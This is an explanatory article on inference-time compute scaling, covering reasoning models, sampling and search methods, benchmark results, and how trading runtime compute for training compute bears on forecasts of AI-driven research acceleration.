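# Inference-time compute scaling as a link between runtime cost and the quality of automated AI researchers

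## What are training efficiency and runtime efficiency, and why were they kept apart?

Inference-time compute scaling means using more computation each time an AI system works on a problem, in order to get a better result. It bears on the long-running question of how fast AI would improve once AI systems did most AI research themselves. The answer depends partly on how good those automated researchers are and how many of them a company can afford to run. Forecasters have usually attributed these to separate kinds of engineering progress, with better training methods making the researchers smarter and lower running costs making them more numerous. Since late 2024, language models that work through a problem at length before answering have made this separation less clear, because a company can now use what it saves on running a model to get better work from the same model.

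### Training compute and runtime compute

Developers pay for computation both to train a model and to run it. *Training compute* is the computation used to produce the model, such as the months that thousands of chips spend turning a mass of text into a language model. *Runtime compute*, also called inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses each time it runs, such as the chip time behind one chatbot reply. The developer pays for training once per model, but runtime costs grow with use. Language models produce output in tokens, which are short chunks of text, and a 2,000-token answer costs roughly twice as much to generate as a 1,000-token answer.

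*Training efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given capability. If last year's model took ten months to train on a cluster of chips, and this year's methods produce an equally good one on the same cluster in one month, training efficiency has risen tenfold. *Runtime efficiency* describes how little compute it takes to run a model of a given capability for a given amount of output. If a new version writes a thousand lines of code as well as the old one in a tenth of the chip time, runtime efficiency has risen tenfold.

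Training efficiency appears to improve very quickly, though nobody has measured it well. A newsletter post published by the research organisation Epoch AI reviews the existing estimates, and its author's personal best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Better data may account for more of this improvement than better algorithms do.

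Forecasters often fold such gains into a single quantity, *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, with methods four times as efficient as some baseline, has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵. This measure is convenient but rough, because it gives an improvement the same multiplier at every scale, which can be badly wrong. Epoch AI reports that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Effective compute in this usual form also leaves out runtime computation, so a technique that gives better answers but takes far more computation per answer is counted only as a gain in training efficiency.

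### Takeoff and the feedback loop

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human intellectual work to doing all of it, and debates about takeoff are mostly about how long it would last. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures it from the point when AI could profitably automate 20% of cognitive tasks, with less than a year of adaptation, to the point when it could do the same for all of them. If AI reached the 20% threshold in 2030 and the 100% threshold in 2033, takeoff would have lasted three years.

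A takeoff might be fast because AI systems would be improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes versions of it by what the AI systems improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or those two plus the factories that make the chips. In a *software intelligence explosion*, software improvements alone keep progress accelerating. For example, even if a laboratory never bought another chip, its automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips produce more research and bring the next round of improvements sooner than the last.

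Each doubling of software efficiency may take longer than the last, because later improvements may be harder to find. Growth models capture this with a parameter called the returns to software research, usually written *r*. Doubling the cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ, so growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With *r* at 1.2, a doubling of effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes less time. With *r* at 0.8, the gain is only about 1.7 times. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%. Because the estimates fall on both sides of 1, fairly small changes in what a model counts as a research gain can change whether it predicts acceleration.

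### The older division of labour

A small invented case shows why it seemed natural to keep the two efficiencies apart. A company owns a fixed stock of chips, enough to run 1,000 automated researchers at once. (An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research tasks with little or no human help.)

Suppose the company's training methods become ten times as efficient. With the same training compute as before, it gets a model that would previously have taken ten times as much. If the new model needs no more compute to run than the old one, the company still has 1,000 researchers, and each is more capable.

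Now suppose that training methods stay the same and running costs fall tenfold. The company can run 10,000 researchers of the same ability as before. Depending on where the saving comes from, it may instead be able to run 1,000 researchers that each finish a task in a tenth of the time. It gets more work done either way, but no single piece of work is better than before.

Epoch AI describes the feedback loop as one in which AI systems get "smarter (or more numerous)", their research improves the software, and the cycle repeats. In a note to its post, Epoch AI links "more numerous" to inference efficiency, which it says is separate from the training efficiency its estimates cover.

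The habit also had a practical basis. For years, more training compute had been the main thing that made models more capable, so researchers measured software progress by how much less training compute was needed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a typical example of the resulting growth model, in which the input is the number of AI researchers and the output is how efficiently an algorithm uses training compute. Runtime efficiency affects the number of researchers, which a forecaster calculates by dividing the available chips by the number needed to run each one. Davidson likewise used "software" to mean the quality of training algorithms, although he already expected that spare runtime compute could boost the capabilities of systems short of human level.

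The division was always an approximation, since some techniques improve both efficiencies at once. One example is DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters (the internal numbers a model computes with), and training it took about 3% as much compute. Models with fewer parameters generally take less compute to run, so the technique improved both training and runtime efficiency.

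Developers could also trade quality against quantity. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a speculative estimate of one possible mix once AI systems match top human professionals. Each tenfold rise in effective compute would allow three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a twentyfold improvement in rank among human professionals, roughly the step from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. A company that wanted a different mix could train a somewhat weaker model that is cheap to run, or a stronger one that costs more. But on the older picture, developers could make this trade only through training. Once a model existed, its quality was fixed, and they could decide only how many copies to run and how fast.

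### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI's release of an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024 is usually treated as the public starting point for reasoning models. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The user or developer pays for the tokens in these steps at runtime, as for any others. OpenAI's announcement post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time spent reasoning on each problem.

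The post's results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, indicate the size of the effect. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function. The increase from 12% to 74% reflects both o1's new training and its longer reasoning. The increase from 74% to 93% is more relevant here because OpenAI achieved it without changing o1, by using more computation on each question, although the last step also relied on the scoring function.

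These are a company's figures for its own product, on problems with definite answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, an outside test on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, reported only modest scores, far below the model's results in mathematics and programming contests. The launch showed that runtime compute can improve quality, but not that it does so equally well for every kind of task. The approach spread anyway, and Epoch AI describes training for reasoning as widespread among frontier models, the most capable of their generation.

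The company in the earlier example has a fixed stock of chips, and each researcher now takes a tenth of the compute to run. The company can still run 10,000 researchers, or it can keep 1,000 and let each think ten times as much, meaning that the model generates ten times as many tokens on the way to an answer. It can also choose something in between, such as 2,000 researchers with five times the old token budget or 5,000 with twice. If *N* is the number of researchers and *b* is the token budget of each, as a multiple of the old one, the company can choose any pair for which *N* × *b* = 10,000.

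Running an automated researcher ten times as fast produces the same answer sooner, while letting it think ten times as much produces a different answer, and a better one if the pattern in o1's exam results carries over to research. That answer may well arrive later, since cheaper tokens are not necessarily generated faster. Changing how much the researcher thinks also requires no new training run, unlike choosing between a strong model and a cheap one. The company can give a hard problem a hundred times the usual token budget in the morning and go back to running thousands of short jobs in the afternoon.

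### Why the distinction matters for feedback

If a company can get better work from its automated researchers by using more compute at runtime, is runtime efficiency still a separate channel through which AI speeds up AI research, or has it become another way of making the researchers smarter?

It matters whether an efficiency gain produces more automated researchers or better ones, because ten times as many researchers are not always worth as much as researchers who are ten times as productive. Davidson points out that doubling the amount of research talent less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work and some work is hard to divide. The same applies to extra copies of an automated researcher, perhaps more so if they all tend to propose the same ideas. A gain that only adds researchers therefore contributes less than proportionally to further progress.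 A gain in the quality of each researcher may avoid this loss, though longer thinking could have diminishing returns of its own.

How much runtime savings are worth to research can determine whether progress slows down or accelerates. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 0.8 doublings of training efficiency and 0.4 doublings of runtime efficiency, and that each doubling of training efficiency is worth a full doubling of research input. A model that leaves out runtime gains has a feedback strength of 0.8, and progress slows down. If runtime gains count as extra copies, at half value because of duplication, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, exactly the threshold between slowing and accelerating. If the company can instead turn its runtime savings into quality worth as much as a training gain, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. The engineering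 is the same in all three cases. The company can still run more copies when that helps research more, so having the choice cannot make it worse off, but how much the choice adds is uncertain.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and count the same chips twice, by taking a model's capability from its best published result and its headcount from the computation needed for a single quick answer. o1's 93% took 1,000 attempts at each problem, so chips that can run 1,000 researchers at one attempt each can run only one at that level of effort. Similarly, a tenfold efficiency gain is not enough to go from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 who each think ten times as much, which takes a hundredfold gain. Treating quality and headcount as independent was reasonable while a model's quality was settled in training. With reasoning models, both depend on the same supply of runtime computation, so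 a forecaster who credits a company with both has to show where the extra computation comes from.

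## How does more computation at runtime produce better answers?

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. A developer who wants to use more computation on a question therefore has to make the model produce more tokens, either in one long text or in many separate ones. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this test-time scaling in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* and note that it typically does not permanently change the model.

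Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, an ordinary answer takes 2,000 tokens, and the developer will pay for 100,000 tokens on one question. That budget buys one very long answer or 50 ordinary ones, and both options cost the same at a fixed price per token. The long answer takes about 17 minutes because each token depends on the tokens before it. The 50 ordinary answers can run side by side on different chips, so they all arrive after 20 seconds. Computation is *serial* when each part has to wait for the part before it, and *parallel* when the parts can run at the same time. Serial computation adds waiting time, while parallel computation requires more hardware to be available at once.

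### Longer reasoning and revision

The simplest way to use extra computation at runtime is to generate a longer chain of reasoning. A model that answers "what is 47 × 86?" immediately has only the computation behind its first token or two to reach 4,042. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is easy, and the model can read its own intermediate results back. A reasoning model does this for thousands of tokens, and can also drop an approach that is going badly and try another.

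All of this computation is serial, and it grows somewhat faster than the length of the text. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) approximate the arithmetic for each token as 2 × (*P* + 2*LDn*), where *P* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *D* the size of the vector that represents each token, and *n* the number of tokens already in the text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the part that depends on length equals the fixed part at about 30,000 tokens, and each token after that takes more than twice the arithmetic of the first.

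A model can also write a complete draft, read it, and write a better one. The example budget covers 50 drafts in a row, which again takes about 17 minutes.

Neither method works well unless the model can recover from its own mistakes. Suppose each step of an argument has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result. A 100-step argument is then correct 37% of the time, and a 500-step argument less than 1% of the time, so reasoning for longer makes the result less reliable. If the model notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the success rates rise to 90% and 61%.

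Developers mostly have to train a model to make good use of longer reasoning. A model trained only to predict text has learned from many finished solutions and comparatively few in which the writer makes an error, notices it and goes back. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems with known answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Attempts in which the model checks a step or abandons a bad approach tend to end correctly more often, so training makes these habits more common. This fits OpenAI's report that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason.

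In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that prompting existing models to correct their mistakes did little for reasoning problems, so they trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 model to revise its answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. They preferred wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit a draft instead of ignoring it. The model needed training to revise well, but this was supervised training on constructed examples, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible way to teach revision.

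The trained model's answers kept improving on average well beyond the four revisions it had seen in training. But further revision also made about 38% of its correct answers incorrect, probably because the training examples never included a correct draft that the model should have left unchanged. Snell and colleagues addressed this by using a vote or a verifier to pick the best answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last one.

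### Independent attempts

In repeated sampling, a developer gives the model the same question many times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being correct, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one correct answer, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give 99.3%. The attempts can run in parallel, so with enough chips 500 take about as long as one.

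Brown and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts help. They used five sets of problems: two of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bug reports and requests from software projects. For most sets, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a session of reading and editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

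Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But more attempts could not give a model an ability it lacked. Eight models from the Pythia family, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

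Coverage is only useful if there is a way to tell which attempt is correct. Test suites and proof checkers do this automatically, though not always reliably. Brown and colleagues tried three selection methods on the word problems. They chose the most common answer, the answer that a separate model scored highest, or an answer based on a combination of the two. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. When the smaller Llama model worked on MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000, but accuracy with the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

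Majority voting can improve accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among five attempts will sometimes pick the right answer by chance, but a vote among 5,000 will almost certainly pick the wrong one. With more samples, the vote more reliably picks the model's most common answer, even on problems where that answer is wrong.

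### Why the real curve is slower than the formula

The formula applies to a single problem. When *p* is 1%, the chance of solving the problem rises from very low to nearly certain within a few hundred attempts. Measured coverage usually rises much more slowly, over thousands of attempts, because a benchmark contains problems of very different difficulty. The table compares two invented benchmarks with the same average success rate of 2.8% per attempt. The first has four equal groups of problems, which a model solves with probability 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. In the second, every problem has the average probability.

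| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem is at 2.8% | Solved in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

In the mixture, ten attempts solve most of the easiest group and little else. A hundred attempts finish the easiest group and solve most of the next. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group, which adds about 25 percentage points to the share solved.

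Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Success on each problem followed the formula. Across all the problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, *ak*⁻ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. They also proved, under mild conditions, that a power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the distribution of very hard problems also follows a power law, with a density proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ as *p* approaches zero.

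The exponent *b* determines how many more attempts further progress takes. Once a model solves most of a benchmark, the negative logarithm of its success rate is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If *b* is 0.5, cutting that share to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts. A developer can estimate *b* with fairly little compute from how success rates vary between problems, without drawing the enormous number of samples needed to trace the curve directly.

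### Search over partial solutions

Repeated sampling wastes computation on finishing attempts that went wrong early on. Tree search is meant to stop those attempts sooner. It needs a *process reward model*, a second model trained to estimate, after each step, how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer.

Snell and colleagues tested a version called beam search. With a budget of 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, it works as follows:

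1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four different continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Scoring and continuing repeat until the solutions are complete.

The 16 candidates in a round can run in parallel, but each round can start only after the previous one has been scored. Lookahead search is a variant that continues each candidate a few steps further before scoring it. Looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute for the same number of candidates.

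They compared these methods with the simpler one of sampling complete answers and using the reward model to choose one, on 500 MATH questions with budgets of up to 256 answers per question. Beam search did clearly better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the budget grew. Lookahead search generally did worst for a given budget. The likely reason is that a more intensive search is also better at finding solutions that the reward model overrates. Some of the selected solutions ended with unnecessary, repetitive steps, and others had only one or two steps in total.

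The results depended heavily on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, giving beam search a larger budget lowered accuracy. On the next two, beam search consistently beat plain sampling. No method made much progress on the hardest level. With revisions, accuracy on easy questions was highest when the whole budget went into one sequence of drafts, while harder questions needed a mix of separate starts and revisions. This makes sense if the first draft of an answer is usually nearly right on an easy question but often takes the wrong approach on a hard one.

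Choosing the best method for each difficulty level could match or beat plain sampling with up to four times less computation, for instance 64 answers per question instead of 256. This saving assumes that each question's difficulty is already known. Estimating it took 2,048 samples per question in this experiment, which the comparison leaves out.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best strategy for using computation at runtime also depends on which model writes the answers and which one scores them. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems. This is a favourable case because every question has a short, definite answer. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues that research on these methods has mostly minimised computation when it should look at the performance of the whole system. A method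 with the fewest operations can still be slow if most of them have to run one after another.

### Agents that act and try again

An agent uses its compute budget in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. A small example is *The Duck*, a program by Tufa Labs that won ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). It plays unfamiliar puzzle games by repeatedly reasoning about the game, writing and running Python code, making a move and looking at what happened.

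A loop of acting and observing the results gives the model information it could not have reached by thinking. A failed test can show a coding agent that its theory of a bug is wrong, while an agent that only rereads its own reasoning may stay convinced. The loop is also the slowest way to use a compute budget, because the agent has to wait for results from outside the model. If a test suite takes five minutes, an agent that tries 20 fixes in a row waits 100 minutes for tests, however fast the model is. Running several agents in parallel helps only if they can usefully try different things without seeing each other's results.

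An agent's results also depend on what it remembers between actions. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that The Duck was built for, gives the player no instructions, so the agent must work out and remember each game's rules. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software. The score rose to 38.3% when the model could retain its earlier reasoning and condense it as the history grew long. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but a gap this large suggests that an agent with a poor memory can waste much of its runtime computation working out the same things again.

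### What a logarithmic axis hides

Charts of runtime scaling usually show a steady gain each time computation is multiplied by a fixed factor. They put computation on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 10 to 100 attempts is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. In the invented mixture above, the first step raises the share of solved problems by about 25 percentage points and the second by about 23, so the two gains look nearly the same on such a chart. At ten cents an attempt, the first step costs an extra $9 per problem and the second an extra $900.

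The usual way of drawing the curves also slightly overstates performance. *SETS* (2025), which presents a method where a model checks and corrects its own samples, spells out the procedure, which is to evaluate every combination of settings at each budget and plot the best score. A developer who has to fix the settings in advance will often score somewhat lower.

### Effort settings in current models

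Users of recent reasoning models can often choose how hard the model should think. ARC Prize runs the same model at several effort settings, which comes close to directly measuring the effect of extra thinking. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of abstract puzzles. The model solved 62.2% of tasks at low effort for $1.68 per task, 71.7% at medium effort for $2.39, and 72.1% at high effort for $2.74. Going from low to medium effort cost 42% more per task and raised the score by 9.5 percentage points. Going from medium to high cost 15% more and raised the score by only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. ARC Prize could not score the maximum setting because requests timed out, so very long serial reasoning can run into practical limits before the budget runs out.

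The newer Claude Opus 5 shows a similar flattening at a higher level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the model scores 97.5% at both settings. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it solved more at maximum effort than at high effort, but missed three that it solved at high effort. Some of that is probably chance variation between runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes levelling off as the typical pattern when thinking time increases.

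GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that more thinking does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six effort levels under two kinds of test software. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider's version preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The costs in the table are for the whole run, not for each game.

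| Effort | Standard software | Provider's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, Astra scored far higher at maximum effort than at medium effort, and the run cost little more than half as much. This is probably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves, though ARC Prize does not report the number of moves by effort level. More thinking per decision can therefore reduce an agent's total computation. More effort does not always help, however, since Astra did worse at low effort than with none. With the provider's version, Astra scored above 96% at every setting, so extra effort could improve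 the score very little.

### A fixed budget on open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is closer to research than puzzles with known solutions are. It consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, selected them for their interest and difficulty. An AI agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step of a proof.

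In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, for $218 and $247, each in about 15 hours. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none with the same budget. Runtime spending evidently does not make up for every difference between models, at least at this scale.

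Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. The benchmark run resolved two of them for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each when failed attempts are included, while the other three cost more than $65,000 each. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce diminishing returns like these. However, the results do not form a clean scaling curve, because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan and some of the money went on solving the same two conjectures again.

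An accounting error makes a more controlled comparison possible. Epoch AI's software charged for Astra's tokens at an older model's prices, so attempts meant to stop at $300 ran to about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that had cost at most $300, which excluded a $405 disproof of a conjecture from 1931. The same run thus gives two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. The comparison is still imperfect because Astra paced itself using an incorrect budget display.

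The number of attempts mattered as well as the budget for each one. Astra resolved two conjectures in all of its ten attempts at them, but two others in only one attempt out of three. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures that remained unsolved, about three each, and all failed. These failures are weak evidence that the problems were out of reach, because a conjecture with a 20% chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time, and one with a 1% chance would remain unsolved 97% of the time.

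Some of the budget also went on writing proofs in a form that Lean accepts, which can be much harder than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI-generated result whose written proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The unsolved problems were not all beyond current methods. Epoch AI's running list of results, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those later solutions don't show whether a larger budget would have been enough for Astra, because people and other AI systems found many of them.

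## How much runtime compute replaces a given amount of training compute?

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same $300 budget for each Erdős conjecture, and only GPT-6 Astra resolved any. A larger budget might have let the other four catch up, or made no difference. The *exchange rate* is the number of factors of ten of runtime compute needed to replace one factor of ten of training compute. If the rate is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute does equally well with ten times the runtime compute. If the rate is 2, it needs 100 times as much.

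To measure the rate, researchers run models that differ in training compute at several runtime budgets and note how much runtime compute each model needs to reach a chosen score, such as 70% on some test. Suppose the better-trained model reaches that score with one unit of runtime compute per question, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 20 units. The base-10 logarithm of 20 is 1.3, so the rate is 1.3.

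Researchers can also calculate the rate from the slopes of two curves. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by *a* points, and a tenfold increase in runtime compute raises it by *b* points, the rate is *a*/*b*. With 20 points for training and 15 for runtime, the rate is again about 1.3.

### Early measurements

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and runtime compute in the board game Hex. Jones used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. A larger search takes more runtime compute. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at many points during training. Jones then tested how well some of these copies played on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

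Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the runtime compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The trade stopped when the search was down to one position, the smallest search possible. Jones had thought of runtime compute as much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

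In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended these experiments for Epoch AI and found that the exchange rate between training and runtime compute changes with the level of play. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much runtime compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, while strong programs needed 13 times as much to make up for a fortyfold cut. Search became more valuable at the highest levels of play because training larger networks was not enough to reach them. At perfect play there was no longer a tradeoff, because a single combination of training and search used the least of both.

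They also fitted curves to other people's published results for several techniques. The table gives the largest trade between training and runtime compute they found for each technique, in factors of ten. They counted a trade only while the marginal rate was better than 6 to 1.

| Technique | Tested on | Change in training compute | Change in runtime compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | Language | 1.2 more | 0.7 less |
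| Pruning | Images | about 1 more | about 1 less |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 less | 1.6 more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming | 3 less | 6 more |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Programming | 1 less | 1.45 more |

The techniques in the top two rows use more training compute to produce a model that needs less compute to run. Pruning, for instance, removes the parameters that matter least. The developer trains the network, deletes the smallest 20% of its parameters, trains it again, and repeats. Shrinking the network to a tenth of its original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

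The sampling results come mostly from AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs for each competition problem. A millionfold increase in runtime compute can replace a thousandfold increase in training compute if AlphaCode can check every candidate, but at most a tenfold increase if it can submit only ten. The thousandfold figure is uncertain because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their curve to twice the range of the data. In similar results for mathematics problems, performance levelled off.

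They drew two rules of thumb from these results. For most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times more runtime compute can cut training compute by a factor of 10. For tasks that involve reasoning in steps or split into easier parts, using 100 to 1,000 times more can cut it by a factor of 100. They excluded tasks that depend on specific knowledge. A model that never learned the date of an obscure treaty is unlikely to work it out by thinking. They could not estimate a rate for chains of reasoning, because in 2023 a model either used one or didn't, so there was no curve to fit.

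### Measurements on reasoning models

Reasoning models with adjustable effort have since made such curves possible. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) combines public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute. It groups the results by training compute and by the number of tokens generated, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

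On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed a total of 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 factors of ten, but these two counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 factors of ten. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about one factor of ten more tokens.

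These rates are close to the older ones, but they are measured in tokens instead of computation. Models with more training compute usually have more parameters, so they use more computation per token. If the models in the better-trained group use about three times as much per token, the older group's 14 times as many tokens amount to only four or five times as much computation. The exchange rate would then be around 0.7, and runtime compute would be a better substitute for training compute than the token-based figure suggests.

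The comparison is also less controlled than Jones's. The models come from different companies, with different data and training methods, and most companies don't publish their training compute. A group of models with less training compute may include recent small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, which would make training compute look less important than it is. Still, on the few tests with enough data, the study shows that runtime compute can still replace training compute in reasoning models, and that the amount needed has not fallen dramatically.

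### A model one generation behind

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord interprets the work of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson as showing that it takes roughly 1,000 times more runtime compute to match 100 times more training compute. This is a rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude of runtime compute per order of magnitude of training compute. Ord's figure is a rounded version of both sources' results. Jones's own rate, 15 times more runtime compute for each tenfold increase in training compute, gives 225 times, and 1,000 times is at the top of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson give for a hundredfold saving in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Ord published by Forethought, gives a range equivalent to rates between 1 and 2.

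| Estimate | To replace 10 times the training | To replace 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 225 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, rules of thumb | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14 times (tokens) | not measured |
| Ord, combined reading | 32 times | 1,000 times |

Training compute increased about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the last column describes a model one generation behind. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 automated researchers on the older model. If each needs 1,000 times its usual runtime compute to match the newer model, the company can run only one.

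The newer model would also use more compute per token. The compute for training a language model grows with the number of parameters times the amount of data, while the compute per token at runtime grows with the parameters alone. If a developer uses 100 times the training compute by increasing both tenfold, each token takes ten times as much compute. The older model, with its enlarged runtime budget, would then use 100 times as much compute as the newer one for equal work, so the same chips could run 100 researchers on the newer model for every one on the older model.

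In this arithmetic, the thousandfold increase is relative to the older model's usual budget. Villalobos and Atkinson instead draw their curves relative to what the better-trained model uses. In their AlphaCode example, to match a larger model trained with ten times the compute, the smaller model needs about 30 times the larger model's runtime compute, which is a thousand times what the smaller model uses for a single answer. A forecaster who borrows a rate has to check which of these budgets it multiplies.

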